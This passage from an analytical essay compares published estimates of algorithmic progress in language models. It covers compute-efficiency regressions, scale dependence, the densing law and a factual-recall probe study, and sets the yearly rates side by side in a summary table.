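A range of 0.3 units is also wide for this purpose because, with k at 0.168, a model at the top needs six times as much compute as one at the bottom, even with identical algorithms. A series that starts with a model near the top and ends with one near the bottom could show about a year of progress even if there was none.

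Short gaps between model releases cause even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Ho and colleagues also reversed the comparison, measuring how much capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. At a k of 0.168, 0.4 units is equivalent to about 11× a year, close to the median from the original comparison. But this conversion depends on k, which is uncertain. The LLaMA 3.1 slope would give 28×, and the slope from all models about 6×.

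Ho and colleagues trust their main method slightly more than these direct estimates, which rest on very little data. Scher disagrees in MIRI's analysis because the main method takes k from only twelve models, fewer than the direct method uses. Scher also objects to leaving out distilled models, partly because developers often don't disclose distillation.

The results by family show that the criticism of k is fair. But using more models in total doesn't make the direct method reliable, because each line still depends on a few records. A 200-fold spread between capability ranges is hard to explain as real differences in progress. The dispute over distilled models matters less here, since including them lowered the main estimate only from 6× to 5× a year.

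Ho and colleagues did a similar check for an earlier period in their 2024 study of language models. They took models with about the same loss as three well-known ones and fitted a line to their compute over time.

| Reference model | Range of loss | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3× |
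| Regression on all models | All | 8.4 months | 2.7× |

The regression estimate falls in the middle of the direct comparisons, which gives some support to its equation. This is little evidence about record-setting models, because Ho and colleagues don't say that they limited these lines to such models. The first two rows also suggest that the direct comparisons are noisy, since their loss ranges overlap but one halving time is 2.5 times as long as the other. Ho and colleagues preferred the regression partly because the direct result depends so much on the reference model.

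### When the true rate depends on scale

If new methods save more compute at larger scales, small academic models and large frontier models improve at different rates. A study's sample then determines which rate it measures, so differences between studies are not necessarily errors in estimating a single true rate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues describe how much compute a new method saves as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method and C FLOP. A single number can describe the improvement if f is the same at every scale, but not if f grows with C.

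Researchers trained small models with up to 29 million parameters, some using a modern transformer and others a "retro" transformer without several improvements made after 2017, such as newer activation functions and position encodings. Loss fell at almost the same rate with scale in both, so those improvements seem to save about the same share of compute at any size. Most of them individually raised compute efficiency by less than 2×.

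The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate savings implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Combining gains from separate papers could therefore overstate progress.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. In the revised version of the paper, it rises from 7.9× at a high loss to 29× at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023.

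| Change | Saving at about 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of parameters and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7× |
| Changes that save the same share at any scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

This is 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20×, or 1.3× a year. People training tiny models would therefore have seen quite different progress from people training large ones, even if they all adopted the same methods.

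Growth in compute can even be mistaken for algorithmic progress, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows with a simple example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger ones, the 2024 study's method would measure a further tenfold gain by 2025, or about 1.4× a year, although nobody improved the algorithms after the switch.

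Gundlach and colleagues make the same point using the compute growth of notable models, about 4.1× a year. A series of modern transformers whose compute grew at that pace would seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers.

Those figures imply that the advantage over LSTMs grows by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer increased training compute fivefold each year, this advantage would grow by about 75% a year without any new ideas. At constant compute, it would not grow. A sample that follows the largest models captures more of this effect than a sample of academic models.

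The estimated rate also depends on what counts as progress. Using an earlier version of the paper, Tadepalli counted only the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale and got about 1.09× a year. That is a sensible estimate of what better algorithms would achieve with no growth in compute, but not of how much less compute a large model needs today than in 2012.

These rates are uncertain for reasons besides the long extrapolation. Better tuning might have improved how LSTMs scale, and it is unclear how closely developers followed the old scaling law before Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the total gain if the gap between the scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the size of that gain is less certain.

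In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho responded to the earlier version, which estimated 2.23× a year, well below his best guess of 10×. Ho finds the argument for scale dependence persuasive, but objects that the dependence might change over such a long extrapolation. He also thinks the result can't be compared cleanly with rates from published models, because the two measure somewhat different things.

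Ho's other objection is that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't explain that, but better data could. Distillation suggests how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, not counting the teacher's training. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data.

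Two comparisons between individual models suggest fairly modest rates. In the first, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. He converts this improvement to between 2× and 5× a year. The second compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier.

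*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware explains about 6× of that drop, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5×, better learning algorithms 5× and better data 8×. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by 40× together, or 1.7× a year. The split is rough, and this rate is much lower than the 4.1× a year that the 2024 study found for models near GPT-2's loss. Even for one reference model, the estimated rate seems to depend heavily on what the model is compared with.

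### A measure on which models hardly improved

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of models. According to the densing law, which was fitted to models with record performance per parameter, the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every three and a half months. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked whether the same trend holds for remembering facts.

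The test has 1,400 questions about facts that range from well known to very obscure, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model must have stored an obscure fact like this to answer correctly, because it can't work it out by reasoning. Storing more facts should take more parameters, however good the training is.

Li fitted this equation to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

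accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points (β₁ = 0.149). If parameters became twice as effective every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should rise each month by

0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.013

or about 15 points a year. The actual rise was 0.0013 a month, or 1.6 points a year, and it was not statistically different from zero. Dividing β₂ by β₁ turns this into a rate. The parameters needed for a given level of recall fell by about 1.3× a year, with an interval of roughly 0.9× to 1.8×, instead of the 11× that the densing law implies.

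The two estimates may differ because one uses the whole sample and the other uses only frontier models, or because they use different tests. Li's comparison with other benchmarks helps separate these explanations by applying the same kind of regression to all open models in the calibration data for which developers had published a score.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Rise at a fixed size (points a month) |
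|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | Factual recall | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |

At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about one point a year on factual recall, even though none of these regressions selects only record-setting models. The choice of test alone can therefore make progress look fast or almost nonexistent. The comparison is imperfect because the regressions use different sets of models and developers chose which scores to publish. The slopes also can't be compared as efficiency rates without knowing how much each score depends on model size.

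The difference between the densing law and the flat average on factual recall must come mostly from the test, because the models' accuracy stays too close to what their size predicts for the choice of models to explain most of it. If the best models had followed the densing law on factual recall while the average stayed flat, they would have pulled ahead of the average by a factor of about 600 in parameters over the 32 months of the data. But when Li estimated the size of each of the 93 calibration models from its accuracy, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true size. The largest overestimate Li reports was sevenfold, for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B.

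Li's result shows that the densing law doesn't extend to obscure facts. Li goes too far in describing this as falsifying the law, because the law's original tests covered reasoning, mathematics and coding as well as knowledge. Li's scoring may also hide some improvement, because a model gets no credit when it declines to answer, and some newer models decline more often.

The result concerns parameters, so it doesn't give a rate for training compute. Newer models of the same size often train on more text, so the compute a typical developer uses to reach a given level of factual recall may even have risen.

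### Published rates side by side

The table below covers language models only. "Partly" in the post-training column means that the scores include gains from training after pre-training, but the compute figures mostly exclude that training. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in MIRI's data, though Grok 4 was an exception.

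| Study | Period | Models counted | Metric | Estimator | Post-training gains | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | About 230, all that met the rules | Loss | Regression | No | 2.7× |
| Same study | To 2023 | Models close to three reference models | Loss | Line at fixed loss | No | 1.7× to 4.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2012–2023 | Small models trained for the study | Loss | Experiments and extrapolation | No | 1.3× at 10^16 FLOP, 2.1× at 10^22 |
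| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Most capable at release | Capability score | Trend in b | Partly | 6× |
| Same study | 2023–2025 | Highest b at release | Capability score | Trend in b | Partly | 9× |
| Same study | 2023–2025 | Record-setters in ten ranges | Capability score | Lines at similar capability | Partly | Median 10× |
| Same study | 2023–2025 | All models | Capability score | Regression | Partly | 20× |
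| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Record-setters among up to 80 models | Average of ten tests | Lines at fixed scores | Partly | Median 16×, weighted mean 57× |
| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | 2023–2025 | Record-setters among 51 open models | Performance per parameter | Line through the highest densities | Partly | 11× (parameters) |
| Li | 2023–2026 | 100 open models | Factual recall | Regression | Partly | 1.3× (parameters) |

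*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a rate of about 3× a year, but bases it on the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate doesn't belong in a table of training rates and isn't independent support for the 3× from the 2024 study.

The lower rates mostly come from older data that exclude post-training, and the higher ones from newer data that include some of it. One exception in Epoch AI's list of estimates is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It reflects some post-training gains but is only 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

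The 3× figure is also uncertain. If Whitfill's first-pass estimate of a ninefold overstatement were right, the 2024 study's rate would fall to about 1.1× a year, below the 1.3× that Gundlach and colleagues found for very small models.

Barnett's range of 3× to 60× spans a factor of 20. A factor of about 3.5 comes from choosing between the median and the weighted mean of the same record series. Both are frontier estimates, so this part of the range doesn't reflect a difference between best and typical practice. A method that fitted each line to more data would be less sensitive to the choice.

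The best evidence on the effect of frontier selection comes from comparisons within a single dataset. In the 2025 study, switching from the most capable models to the records in b raised the rate by a factor of 1.5, while the regression on all models gave a higher rate than either. The effect appears larger in the data from Mertens and colleagues. If the 50-fold fall in the least compute and the 7.5-fold average gain among major developers both happened over the full two and a half years of data, the rates would be about 5× and 2.2× a year, which differ by slightly more than a factor of two. This probably overstates the effect of selection, because the record-setter was a distilled model.

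A reasonable guess is therefore that frontier selection explains a factor of 1.5 to 2 of the 20-fold gap, or roughly 15% to 25% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The effect could also be close to zero, because the 2025 estimates depend heavily on k.

Post-training could explain most of the remaining factor of about three or four. Ho lists the gain from early reasoning models as roughly 10× on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Spread over the 28 months of MIRI's longer record series, that is about 2.7× a year. Distillation, training aimed at the tests and errors in compute estimates could account for the rest, but no study has measured their separate contributions on the same models.
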